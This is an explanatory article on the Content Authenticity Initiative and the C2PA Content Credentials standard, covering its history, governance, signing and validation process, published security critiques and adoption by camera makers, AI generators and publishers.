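# The Content Authenticity Initiative and Content Credentials

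## What the initiative is, who runs it and who belongs to it

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a coalition that Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced in November 2019 and still runs. It promotes Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to an image, video or sound file that show how it was made and what happened to it afterwards, including any use of AI. A separate standards body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the technical specification for these records. The two groups are easy to confuse because they share members, people and much of their history.

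Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) said that pictures can mislead viewers because viewers do not know who altered them or what was changed. Creators had a related complaint, because a photographer's name normally sits in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the pixels, where anyone can rewrite or delete it. Andy Parsons, who directs the CAI at Adobe, wrote in *CAI Achieves Milestone* that most files appear online without that information intact.

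There are three broad ways to help people judge whether a file is authentic. Recording provenance means attaching a signed record of the file's origin and edits as people create and change it. Invisible watermarking means hiding a signal in the pixels or sound, where it can survive after the attached record is lost. Detection means examining a finished file for signs of fakery, without help from whoever made it.

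The CAI chose to focus on provenance mostly because its founders expected that detection software would fail to keep up with better forgeries. In its slides, Adobe (2020) cited an accuracy of 65% in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest for such software. That figure is now very old, but the founders' argument doesn't really depend on it. The news-standards body IPTC explains in its FAQ on Content Credentials that software reading a credential extracts what the creator or publisher put there and checks that nobody has tampered with it since. Because the CAI chose provenance over detection, this software does not test for AI.

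### The launch, the white paper and the turn to AI

Adobe announced the initiative on 4 November 2019 at Adobe MAX, its conference for designers and photographers, with The New York Times Company and Twitter as partners. Adobe was the senior partner, as its engineers were already exploring an architecture and it demonstrated a prototype inside Photoshop. In the press release, Adobe (2019) described an opt-in system for attaching attribution data to work that creators and publishers chose to share. The Times's head of research and development spoke of trusted news in the same release, and Twitter's head of trust and safety spoke of media literacy, but neither company promised to build or display anything.

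Misinformation was the immediate worry. In May 2019, a doctored video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk, and Facebook refused to take it down. In slides from 2020, Adobe gave that clip as the answer to "Why now?". The clip was made without AI. A speaker on TVNewsCheck's *Talking TV* recalled that the footage had simply been slowed down.

The design followed in August 2020, in a white paper with eleven authors. They came from Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft, the Times, the image-verification company Truepic, the human-rights video organisation WITNESS, Stanford and Berkeley. Twitter supplied one contributor and no author. Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues, in *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, proposed two building blocks:

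- An *assertion* is a single statement about a file, such as the camera used or an edit made.
- A *claim* gathers up hashes of the assertions (short digital fingerprints that change if the data change), adds a hash of the file itself, and carries a digital signature over the whole.

Each later stage of editing adds a new claim that refers to the previous one, forming a chain. The C2PA standard keeps this basic design, and the signed package is now called a *manifest*.

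The stated goals included privacy, usefulness to people throughout the world, and compatibility with their existing tools. The goal with the largest consequences was that CAI specifications should not include judgements about whether provenance data are "good" or "bad", and should establish only that the data belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. A valid credential can therefore accompany a staged photograph, or a real one with a false caption. The C2PA later adopted nearly the same wording for this goal in its guiding principles.

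Rosenthol and colleagues worked through three cases: a photojournalist, a creative professional and a human-rights activist. The signature would usually belong to the maker of the camera or software, so that the activist could stay anonymous. A later user could also redact an assertion, such as a location, which would leave a record that an assertion of that type had been removed. In the photojournalist's case, they made the large assumption that social platforms would preserve the data through compression and cropping and add their own changes to the chain, though Twitter was the only contributor whose main business was a social platform.

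WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) is the most useful early review, because WITNESS co-wrote the white paper and still listed what it lacked. WITNESS approved of optional identity and of redaction. But it noted that nobody had settled who would govern the trust list, the list of certificate issuers whose signatures count, and that outsiders could not audit the tools. Five years later, the C2PA addressed some of these gaps with its Conformance Program, which certifies products.

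Twitter's involvement grew before it ended. C2PA (2021) announced on 13 May 2021 that Twitter had joined its steering committee. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Twitter was not among the committee members that C2PA (2024) named in May 2024. The lowest tier of the C2PA's November 2026 roster includes an "X", but nothing identifies it as the social network.

X has meanwhile pursued its own labels. In January 2026, Musk teased a warning for edited images without explaining how the company would decide which images qualified (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk teases a new image-labeling system for X*). In November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X, one of the initiative's three launch partners, was testing automatic detection and tagging of AI posts, a method that the white paper predicted would fall behind.

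The initiative's emphasis also moved toward AI-generated media. In 2019 Adobe talked about attribution, and the white paper mentioned AI mainly as another editing technique. The change is visible by spring 2023 in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*. Adobe had just launched Firefly, an image generator that attaches a credential naming the model to everything it produces, and the C2PA had extended its specification to describe AI-generated ingredients. In one week of February 2024, Meta announced tools to find C2PA data and label AI images automatically, and OpenAI said it would add such data to its images, according to Axios' *Inside the battle to label digital content as AI-generated media spreads* (2024). By July 2026 the C2PA was publishing a guide to marking synthetic and non-synthetic media, introduced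 in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

Adobe presents this as continuity, and in a sense it is, since the same record can hold either kind of fact. But the two purposes can conflict. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added C2PA data only to images with AI edits. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) called this backward, because the original pitch was to prove that a real photograph is real. A missing record would be a warning if every genuine photograph carried one, but if only AI images do, anyone who strips the record off ends up with something that looks like an ordinary photo. PetaPixel blamed the CAI as much as Samsung, saying it gave members too little guidance.

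### Who does what

The C2PA grew out of two projects, the CAI and Project Origin. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times founded Project Origin in 2019 to protect news in particular. According to the C2PA, the plan was to attach signals to a published story or video so that readers could check its integrity. In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the C2PA to turn both efforts into a single technical standard. Its legal home is the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that gives standards groups a ready-made corporate structure and is affiliated with the Linux Foundation.

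Specification work moved to the C2PA, and the CAI kept nearly everything else. It recruits members, runs events, and provides media-literacy material and an online course for developers, which it launched in 2025. It also maintains the open-source code that most newcomers would start with, which consists of a core library in the programming language Rust and a command-line tool that reads, signs and verifies credentials.

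The initiative also lobbies. Its *5,000 members* (2025) included helping policymakers "shape legislation" among the initiative's goals. Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) called for laws that would require AI developers to build provenance into their tools and require platforms to carry and display it.

A third group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), deals with the creator's identity. The white paper had treated identity as a type of assertion, but the C2PA removed several such assertions from version 2.0 of its core standard, and CAWG took them over in early 2024. CAWG's specifications extend the C2PA record so that a person or organisation can bind a verifiable identity to a file. The group began under Adobe's leadership and moved to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body for digital identity, in March 2025. In October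 2026 its co-chairs, Eric Scouten of Adobe and Scott Perry of the Digital Governance Institute, announced plans to make it a Joint Development Foundation project alongside the C2PA. It is also taking a new name, the Coalition for Creator Claims and Attribution (C3A).

In late November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* listed eleven organisations on the steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Google, OpenAI and Meta joined during 2024, and TikTok moved up from the middle tier in July 2026, as C2PA (2026) announced. Four of the six founders remain on the committee. Arm has dropped to the middle tier and Intel to the lowest, which also includes The New York Times, a founder of both predecessor projects. Apple is not on the roster. The committee is now made up much more of companies that generate and distribute media, with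 less representation from the chipmakers and publishers that helped to start it.

### What membership means

Joining the CAI is free. The CAI's *Our members* lists prototype support, news, events and contact with other members as benefits, and mentions no duty to sign files or to preserve or display credentials. This helps to explain PetaPixel's complaint about guidance, because the CAI can advise a company like Samsung but has little to withhold from it when membership is free.

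C2PA membership is more demanding and has three levels. The C2PA fills steering seats by invitation, takes general members by application, and leaves the contributor level open (C2PA, 2025). The membership agreement and charter, which follow the Joint Development Foundation's template, set the terms. Steering and general members must also join the Linux Foundation and sign a sponsorship agreement with fees. Contributors are exempt from the sponsorship requirement, but they may join only the working groups the steering committee designates and have no say in decisions that require a supermajority vote.

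The CAI's membership has grown quickly. Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) reported "hundreds" of members, and ONA22's *Content Authenticity Initiative* more than 750 in 2022. The CAI passed 1,000 in spring 2023, and Adobe counted more than 3,700 in October 2024. The 5,000th member joined in mid-2025, eight months after the 4,000th. The latest figure, from the CAI's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, is more than 6,000.

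These are counts of sign-ups, and they include individuals. The CAI's public directory listed 1,053 names in September 2026, about one for every six members the CAI claims. The directory covers formal institutions, corporate partners and members who chose to publish a profile, so the larger number could still be right. But outsiders cannot check most of the membership, or tell how many members are companies able to put credentials into a product.

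The C2PA added to the confusion in February 2026, when it wrote that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials (C2PA, 2026). Its own roster listed roughly 500 names that November. Adobe's 2025 slides for US state legislators listed a little over 200 members for the C2PA and more than 5,000 for the CAI. The 6,000 figure is almost certainly the CAI's membership count, with CAI members described as "affiliates". The claim that they all had live applications is hard to believe, because anyone can join the CAI without building anything.

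### How much of it is Adobe

Adobe runs nearly all of the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI). The initiative is a unit within Adobe and has no employees of its own. Its director, principal engineer and chief architect all work for the company. Adobe's programmers do almost all the work on the open-source code, and outside contributors to the main library work under an Adobe licence agreement. The CAI's documentation also refers readers to Adobe's proprietary Inspect tool for checking files. Because the CAI is not a separate legal entity, Adobe presumably controls its name as well. Adobe launched a paid provenance service for businesses in 2025, so a law requiring provenance data would probably bring it customers.

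Adobe responds that the most important parts are open. Anyone may copy, change and reuse the code under its open-source licence, and anyone may implement the standard without paying royalties. Adobe also stresses that the standard is, in the words of Creativity Squared, "not an Adobe technology". The C2PA's charter supports this reasonably well. Each steering member has one vote, and if the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs three-quarters of the active members. With all eleven taking part, that means nine votes, so any three members can block a proposal, and Adobe alone can neither pass nor stop one. The other members could also demote Adobe to the middle tier by the same three-quarters margin. A working group needs the steering committee's approval to use the C2PA's trademarks.

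Influence in a standards body depends on who writes the drafts as well as who votes, and Adobe's position is stronger in drafting. The Content Authenticity Initiative noted in 2024 slides that Adobe chaired the C2PA's technical working group. The chair was Leonard Rosenthol, the white paper's first-named author. In the Copyright Society's *Copyright and Tech Paper Trail* (2025), Rosenthol spoke of chairing the C2PA since its founding, but the charter names Andrew Jenks of Microsoft as the first chairperson, and Clement Wolf held that post in July 2026. Adobe employees have led the CAI, co-chaired CAWG and run the C2PA's main drafting group. An open licence would let another company take over the code if Adobe lost interest, but that company would have to find its own engineers because nearly all the current maintainers work for Adobe.

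## How a Content Credential is made and checked, and where that fails

Suppose a photographer takes a picture on a phone that supports the C2PA standard, crops it on a laptop and sends it to a newspaper, and a reader then wants to check it. Each step adds data to the file or relies on data already there.

### Signing the picture

When the photographer takes a photo, the camera app writes its assertions, such as the time and the phone model. The C2PA's implementation guidance requires one assertion, a list of actions. An app that records a file's creation must also give a source type, which distinguishes, for example, a camera capture from the output of an AI model.

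The app then computes a hash of the picture. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash however large the file is. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole picture.

The manifest usually sits inside the picture file, so a hash of the entire file would have to cover itself. The specification avoids this with an *exclusion range*, a stretch of bytes that the hash skips. If *x* is the file and *E* the excluded bytes, the app stores *h*(*x* without *E*), which protects only the bytes outside *E*.

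Next, the app puts hashes of all the assertions, including the assertion that holds the picture's own hash, into the claim. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only this app or device should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. The public key comes in a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the key's holder. The manifest contains the assertions, the claim, the signature and the certificate.

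The app can also request a timestamp by sending a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed record of the time. A validator can then confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired or been revoked.

Cropping the picture changes its bytes, so the old hash no longer matches. The editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash, a record of the crop and a pointer to the first manifest, which stays in the file. The reader's software can still check the phone's signature on the first manifest. But it can't recompute the first hash, because the cropped-out pixels are gone, so it has to rely on the editing program to have checked the original.

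### What a validator reports

Version 2.0 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out the order of a validator's steps. The validator finds the newest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the timestamp and any revocation information. Next it checks the assertions and the earlier manifests, and finally the hash of the picture.

In its white paper, C2PA (2025) distinguishes three grades of result. A manifest is *well-formed* if it has the structure the specification requires. It is *valid* if its signature and hashes also pass verification, and *trusted* if the certificate also leads back to an issuer on a trust list.

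| What happened to the picture | What the validator should report |
|---|---|
| Nothing since a listed signer signed it | Valid and trusted |
| Somebody changed one pixel | Invalid, because the hashes don't match |
| Somebody removed the manifest | No Content Credential |
| A signer outside the trust list signed it | Valid but not trusted |
| A listed signer stated something false | Valid and trusted |

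A failed hash check is weaker evidence of forgery than it sounds, because harmless recompression changes the hash just as a malicious edit does. "Invalid" means only that the bytes differ. Removing the manifest entirely produces no warning, and the C2PA says in its security document that the design offers no protection against this.

The false statement gets the same result as the honest one because no step in the procedure examines the scene. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that the viewer's trust in the picture has to come from trust in the signer. A valid manifest can't establish that the event took place, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as support for a chain of custody, which can matter a great deal to a picture editor.

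### Whose signatures count

For most of the standard's life, joining the CAI's "interim trust list" took little more than emailing in a certificate, according to Kaptur (2026), a trade publication on visual technology. The C2PA planned to keep accepting new certificates until 31 December 2025. Until then, its Verify site would still show the resulting manifests as trusted, with a disclaimer that they used an older trust model. Two official lists have replaced the interim one, one for issuers of signing certificates and one for time-stamping authorities.

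Companies now join the official signing list through the C2PA's Conformance Program. Paquin (2025), a member of the C2PA's technical working group, dates the program's version 0.1 to June 2025, and the full public launch followed in October. According to Kaptur, only products that have passed the program can produce signatures that validate as trusted. The program sets rules for how a product handles its keys and builds its manifests, and for which metadata it may sign automatically.

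The program also grades security. Young and colleagues explain that signing certificates began to carry a security level with version 2.3 of the specification. This should let platforms treat a record from well-protected hardware differently from one signed in a less secure setting, but the C2PA still has to work out how platforms should display the difference.

The tighter rules also narrowed what a signature means. Kaptur notes that the core signature now authenticates only the tool, such as the camera or editing program, and not the publisher or creator. A newspaper that wants to vouch for a picture has to add a second signature under the separate CAWG specification. The label "trusted" therefore refers only to the tool, which a dishonest person can also use.

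The specification has changed quickly. Version 2.2 came out in May 2025, version 2.3 on 5 January 2026 (C2PA, *Content Credentials*, 2026), and version 2.4 in April. The current version, 2.5, is dated 9 October 2026.

### Recovering a lost manifest

Anyone can strip off a manifest, so the C2PA and the CAI have worked on ways to find it again. Quinn (2025), in slides for IPTC, calls the combination of signed metadata with watermarks and fingerprints "Durable Content Credentials".

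To add an invisible watermark, a program hides an identifier in the pixels before publication and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If the file later loses its manifest, a decoder reads the identifier and looks up the stored copy. Adobe has released TrustMark, a simple open-source watermark, for this purpose. As Quinn points out, somebody still has to store the identifiers and the metadata, and the lookup works only as long as that repository is maintained.

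A fingerprint is a "soft" hash computed from a picture without changing it. Pictures that look similar get similar hashes, so software can compute one from a file stripped of its credential and search a database for a near match. This tolerance lets a fingerprint survive recompression, but it also means two different pictures can match. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting can't deliver high-confidence results and gets expensive at scale, though they would keep it for investigators who examine files by hand.

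Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of watermarks. But they expect watermarks to survive ordinary editing, which is the more common problem. A watermark is therefore a good remedy for careless platforms but a much weaker one against somebody determined to erase a picture's history.

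### The Maryland study

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside examination of the standard. Nine of its eleven authors are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Another works at the US National Security Agency, and the last, Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, published a long list of C2PA flaws in 2025.

They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program, and their April summary extends the criticism to version 2.4. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of the C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers model a protocol mathematically and work out which sequences of events could lead an honest participant to accept a result, including those in which an attacker interferes. If the signer and the validator can finish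 one of these sequences with different timestamps, the protocol doesn't guarantee that they agree on the timestamp.

Golaszewski and colleagues found only two security goals that the specifications claim to meet:

- *Claim integrity*: conforming validators can detect tampering with the credential.
- *Weak file integrity*: they can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range.

They argued that any such system also needs three more:

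- *Timestamp agreement*: signer and validator agree on the time.
- *Validator consistency*: validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict.
- *Strong file integrity*: validators detect a change anywhere in the file.

Their conclusion was that the C2PA achieves none of the five.

That conclusion depends mostly on revocation. When a key leaks, the issuer is supposed to revoke the certificate, but the specification makes checking for this optional, for privacy reasons. The only method it permits is a protocol called OCSP, in which the validator asks a server about one particular certificate, and that request can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the specification forbids the more private alternative, a revocation list that software downloads whole.

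Their example is an AI image signed with a Nikon camera. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) had described the same gap the previous September, and added that the C2PA's software kit already contained code to check for revocation. This looks like the easiest of the serious problems to fix, and so the least excusable.

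Somebody with a stolen key can sign anything, and if validators ignore revocation, no other safeguard helps, so this one flaw defeats all five goals. But while the key stays secret, changing a pixel outside the exclusion range still breaks the hash, and the study calls the underlying cryptography "battle tested".

An attacker can replace a Content Credential's timestamp undetected, without stealing a key. The timestamp protects the signature, which protects the picture, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The CAI's own Verify site displayed altered dates. An honest time-stamping authority won't backdate, so a replacement should only be able to make a picture look newer than it is, but that could still confuse a court about which of two pictures came first.

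Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in the exclusion range so that users can remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the location in one such photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without any warning. They would rather protect the whole file and handle later removals with additional signatures.

In October 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan showed in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that validators would accept a picture whose visible contents had changed after its trusted timestamp. Buchanan considered recommending that the C2PA abolish exclusions, the parts of a file that the signature doesn't cover, but some file formats effectively require them. PNG files, for example, contain checksums that software must correct after it inserts the signature. Buchanan instead proposes that the specification list exactly which parts of each format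 a signer may exclude, and that validators enforce the list.

Expiry can make a file fail validation even when nobody has attacked it. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. According to the C2PA's security document, validators can keep validating manifests indefinitely. Timestamps are supposed to make that possible, but they are optional. An archive that depends on these records would be wise to require timestamps.

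Golaszewski and colleagues examined certification last. They found conforming validators that disagreed about the same file, in some cases about whether AI had generated it, although the Content Authenticity Initiative says the Conformance Program ensures that implementations behave "consistently and predictably". They trace this partly to the certification process, which relies on companies' own reports and doesn't examine a product's source code or test how it functions. They also found no security requirements for validators. This is compatible with Kaptur's description of the program as stringent, since the rules in that description apply to tools that sign files, but the reader in the example depends just as much on the tool that checks them.

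The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification have since included some of the changes the study suggested, but version 2.4 addressed none of its concerns. The researchers last revised the full paper on 2 June 2026, four months before version 2.5, so their results don't show how much the current specification fixes. A fix in the specification also helps readers only once the validators they use adopt it.

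### When the signals mislead or disagree

Paquin and the C2PA's first chairperson, Andrew Jenks, co-wrote Microsoft's January report, which makes its caution more telling. Young and colleagues worry about *reversal attacks*, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. These attacks exploit how people interpret a signal as well as how software produces it. For instance, a bare notice that AI was involved could refer to a retouched corner or an entirely invented scene, and a viewer who can't tell which may dismiss a real photograph. The report therefore suggests that verification sites consider showing where in a picture the edits occurred, with thumbnails of earlier versions if possible.

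Young and colleagues' main technical proposal is to join signed manifests to invisible watermarks. If the manifest is present, the validator checks it. If somebody has stripped it off, the validator uses the watermark to find a stored copy and checks that instead. They call the result *high-confidence validation* if the signing took place in a secure environment. They suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and that companies offer weaker signals to forensic investigators.

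Using a watermark to recover a stripped manifest is sensible, but it doesn't address the Maryland findings. The recovered manifest goes through the same validator, so if that validator ignores revoked certificates, the watermark only makes a bad record more likely to survive. The insiders and the critics have fairly similar views on this point. Young and colleagues also say that maintainers must update trusted-signer lists after security incidents, and that certificates must accurately represent a product's security.

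According to the report, an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence authentication without secure hardware, so some genuine photographs will fall short of that standard. The public may also wrongly discredit authentic pictures that have no provenance record. Public watermark detectors let attackers test their methods, so the report calls for safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies release the detectors.

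Joining the two systems also requires somebody to compare their results. Nemecek and colleagues produced files with a valid manifest describing human editing and a watermark identifying the same picture as AI-generated. Each signal passed its own check because manifest validators and watermark detectors run independently. The specification doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, so omitting this broke no cryptographic rule.

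The researchers started with 500 AI-generated images, each with a 256-bit watermark. They counted a watermark as present if the detector recovered at least 75% of the bits, or 192. Random guessing would get about 128 right, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above chance and false alarms should be extremely rare. They also tested compressed and cropped copies, and copies that imitated a screenshot passing through social media. Their joint check, which looks for contradictions between the two signals, classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

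That perfect score shows that the comparison is easy when one team controls both systems. The researchers signed the files with a certificate they had issued themselves, so a validator using the official trust list should have graded the manifests as valid but not trusted. They also knew which watermark to look for. Companies keep some watermarks private, and a validator that can't read a watermark can't compare it with the manifest.

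## Who signs media: cameras, editing software, AI generators and publishers

A validator can't check whether a signer's statements are true, so the value of a Content Credential depends on who or what signed the file and at what point in its history.

### Cameras and phones

A camera can sign a picture before anyone can edit it. The signature is evidence that a certain kind of device produced the pixels at roughly the stated time. It is much weaker evidence about the scene, because the photographer may have staged it or photographed a screen.

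Leica released the first camera with built-in credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Other makers followed, but a validator that recognises one maker's certificates may not recognise another's.

| Maker | First models | Start | List that covers the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P | October 2023 | The C2PA's old interim list |
| Sony | α1 and α7S III | March 2024 | Sony's own |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | July 2025 | Canon's own |
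| Nikon | Z6III | August 2025 | None, since Nikon revoked them |
| Google | Pixel phones | September 2025 | The C2PA's official list |
| Vivo | X300 phones | October 2025 | The C2PA's official list |

A maker with its own trust list decides which certificates to accept and usually runs its own checking service. Canon's service can confirm a Canon photograph, while a validator that uses only the C2PA's official list should rate the same file as valid but not trusted. As of mid-2026, no dedicated camera had passed the Conformance Program. The certified capture tools were all phone cameras and apps, so the official list did not cover the cameras that most photojournalists carry.

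Sony says in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that it has sat on the C2PA's steering committee since March 2022 and now serves as co-chair, yet its cameras are uncertified. Photographers who want signed pictures need a licence, which costs $24.99 a year. They can then upload a picture to Sony and receive a web link to a report on how they took and edited it. Sony's cameras also record depth, which its service uses to detect when someone has photographed an image on a screen instead of a real, three-dimensional subject. Sony acknowledges that the report doesn't verify whether a photograph shows what somebody claims it shows.

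On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let the Z6III embed Content Credentials. Within days, a flaw emerged that let a user combine an image from elsewhere with an authentic photograph and have the camera sign the result as if all of it were genuine. By 5 September Nikon had suspended its authenticity service, and it later revoked the certificates.

The camera's software applied a real signature to something it should have refused to sign, so nobody had to steal a key or break any cryptography. Revoking the certificates also casts doubt on genuine pictures signed with them, and the Maryland study found that some validators ignored revocation.

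In 2026, researchers showed that someone who takes control of a certified Android phone's operating system can make the phone sign false images. Google acknowledged the problem but called a fix infeasible.

### Apple's Reference Image

Apple announced Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, as an optional mode for the phone's main camera. Apple designed it with attackers who control the phone's software in mind. Apple (2026) argues that existing systems sign too late, because they sign after the software has turned the sensor's raw output into a viewable picture, and by then an attacker may have replaced it.

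Reference Image therefore moves the first signature into the sensor:

1. The sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them.
2. A separate security chip signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom.
3. The phone stores the signed data as a "digital negative", with one timestamp from before the capture and another from after it.
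4. If the photographer chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing data that Apple itself can't see. The servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture, and apply Apple's own signature.

The two timestamps limit when the photograph could have been taken. The phone requests a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average, so the window should be fairly narrow if the phone is connected and much wider if it has had no signal for a day. Both timestamps are part of the signed data, whereas an attacker can replace the timestamp on a Content Credential without breaking its signature.

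The finished reference image accompanies the ordinary photograph, which the owner can edit freely. A viewer can compare the two to see what changed. Content Credentials instead try to document each edit, so they depend on every editing program in the chain. Apple rightly criticises this dependence.

The two systems don't appear to work together yet. Cult of Mac reported in August, from a test version of iOS, that Reference Image apparently wasn't based on C2PA, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes the design as moving trust away from the standard. In principle they would fit together well, since a reference image could establish what the sensor captured and a Content Credential could record what a newspaper did with it afterwards.

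Sam Gregory of WITNESS has worked on trustworthy camera apps for more than a decade and helped write the C2PA's assessment of possible harms. Apple briefed him before it launched Reference Image. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls the feature serious engineering and the most reliable method of capture so far. He credits Apple with separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity, and with planning for the protections to fail. Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, according to passages of its post quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026).

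Some of this still depends on trusting Apple. Outside experts can examine the software that develops the negatives, but Apple also uses a private AI model to check whether the raw data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. Gregory thinks the secrecy is defensible, since publishing the model would help forgers. He also notes that Apple doesn't say whether it checks for photographs of screens. InfoQ reports that software developers raised the same objection. Without such a check, a genuine reference image could be a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a good monitor.

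It is also available on only two iPhone models so far, and iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports launch restrictions in China and the EU.

### Editing software

Adobe first put the technology into Photoshop in October 2020 and has since added it to Lightroom, Premiere and most of its other creative programs. Capture One, a rival photo editor, added it in October 2024, and the design service Canva in November 2025. As of mid-2026, no desktop editing program, including Photoshop, had passed the Conformance Program.

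An editing program's signature covers only what the program itself did, so if a file arrives without a manifest, its recorded history starts when the program opens it. Somebody could open an unsigned AI image, crop it and export it with a credential that accurately records the crop but contains nothing about AI. A reader who took that credential for the image's full history would be misled.

In spring 2024, Meta began labeling Facebook and Instagram posts "Made with AI", based partly on provenance data in the files. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs in which they had used one of Photoshop's AI tools only to remove a speck or a minor distraction. The data were correct, since AI had altered some pixels, but the label implied that AI had made the whole picture.

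In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". That September, for pictures that AI had only edited, it moved the label into a menu. Credentials can already distinguish AI-edited pictures from AI-generated ones. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists "Edited using Generative AI", "Pure algorithmic media" and a digital capture from real life among the available descriptions. So the fault lay mostly in how Meta condensed the record. Editing tools also contributed, because people who use an AI-assisted retouching brush may not realise that it leaves a permanent record in the file's history.

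Apple has marked AI edits too, but in its own metadata. 9to5Mac quoted Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying the company updates a photo's metadata even when someone removes a small detail such as a water bottle.

### AI generators

An AI generator is the easiest signer to believe, because the company running it knows that a model made the image and rarely has a reason to claim this falsely. The source type in the manifest marks the file as AI output. The main danger is a reversal attack, in which someone puts that mark on a real photograph.

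Google's Gemini began attaching credentials in August 2025, after Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's image generator. Many others followed in 2026, including Grok Imagine in April, the music generator Suno in August, Anthropic's Claude in September and Mistral's Vibe in December. Relatively few generators sign with certificates on the official trust list. OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and the video company HeyGen do, while Firefly, the initiative's own showcase, has relied on the interim list.

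Google also puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into its AI output. Gregory describes the watermark as complementary to C2PA. A generator is well placed to add both a watermark and a C2PA record because it controls the pixels and the attached record from the start.

The largest gap is in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software that runs a model adds the credential, because it holds the signing key. Black Forest Labs, for instance, signs images from the paid online service for its Flux models, but somebody who runs one of its open-weight models at home can leave out the signing step, and no standard can prevent this. Commercial tools can leave out signing too, and Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated that even a signer that uses C2PA can fail to disclose that AI was involved.

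A trusted credential stating that AI made a picture is therefore good evidence that it did, but the lack of one is hardly evidence of anything, particularly because the people most intent on deceiving others have the strongest reasons to choose a tool that doesn't sign.

### Publishers and governments

Readers can use a publisher's signature to check that a video comes from the BBC, for example, and that nobody has altered it since publication. This is useful against impostors who put a broadcaster's logo on a fake report, but it doesn't guarantee that the publisher's own reporting is accurate.

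The BBC began its first public trial of Content Credentials on 4 March 2024, when its fact-checking team, BBC Verify, started attaching them to show readers how it had verified material. Outside analysts showed that one of the featured videos, about gang violence in Haiti, had gunfire from an older recording dubbed over it. On 28 March the BBC published a correction and muted the passage, and it later described the feature as a pilot. World Privacy Forum cites a correction of this kind among the limits of the technology. The credential correctly showed who had checked the video, but the check was wrong, and a signed account of it probably made the mistake more persuasive.

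Governments have started to sign as well. US government guidance from January 2025 urged organisations to begin preparing for Content Credentials even though the standards were still changing. In October 2026 the UK's Government Communications began trialling them on some of its digital content. The public is invited to use Adobe's Inspect tool to see who created an item, whether anyone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel.

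The British announcement slightly overstates what the credentials can do. It says they help people check that nobody has altered content in a "misleading" way, but a validator can't determine whether a change is misleading. The trial also covers only some content, so a genuine government post may have no credential.

In July 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, became one of the few publishers with a certified product on the official trust list. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article on a provenance summit in Tokyo that October, the Japanese technology writer Kodera (小寺, 2026) argues that people once hoped signatures would expose fakes, but that the task now is to get them onto genuine material, because AI video can look flawless.

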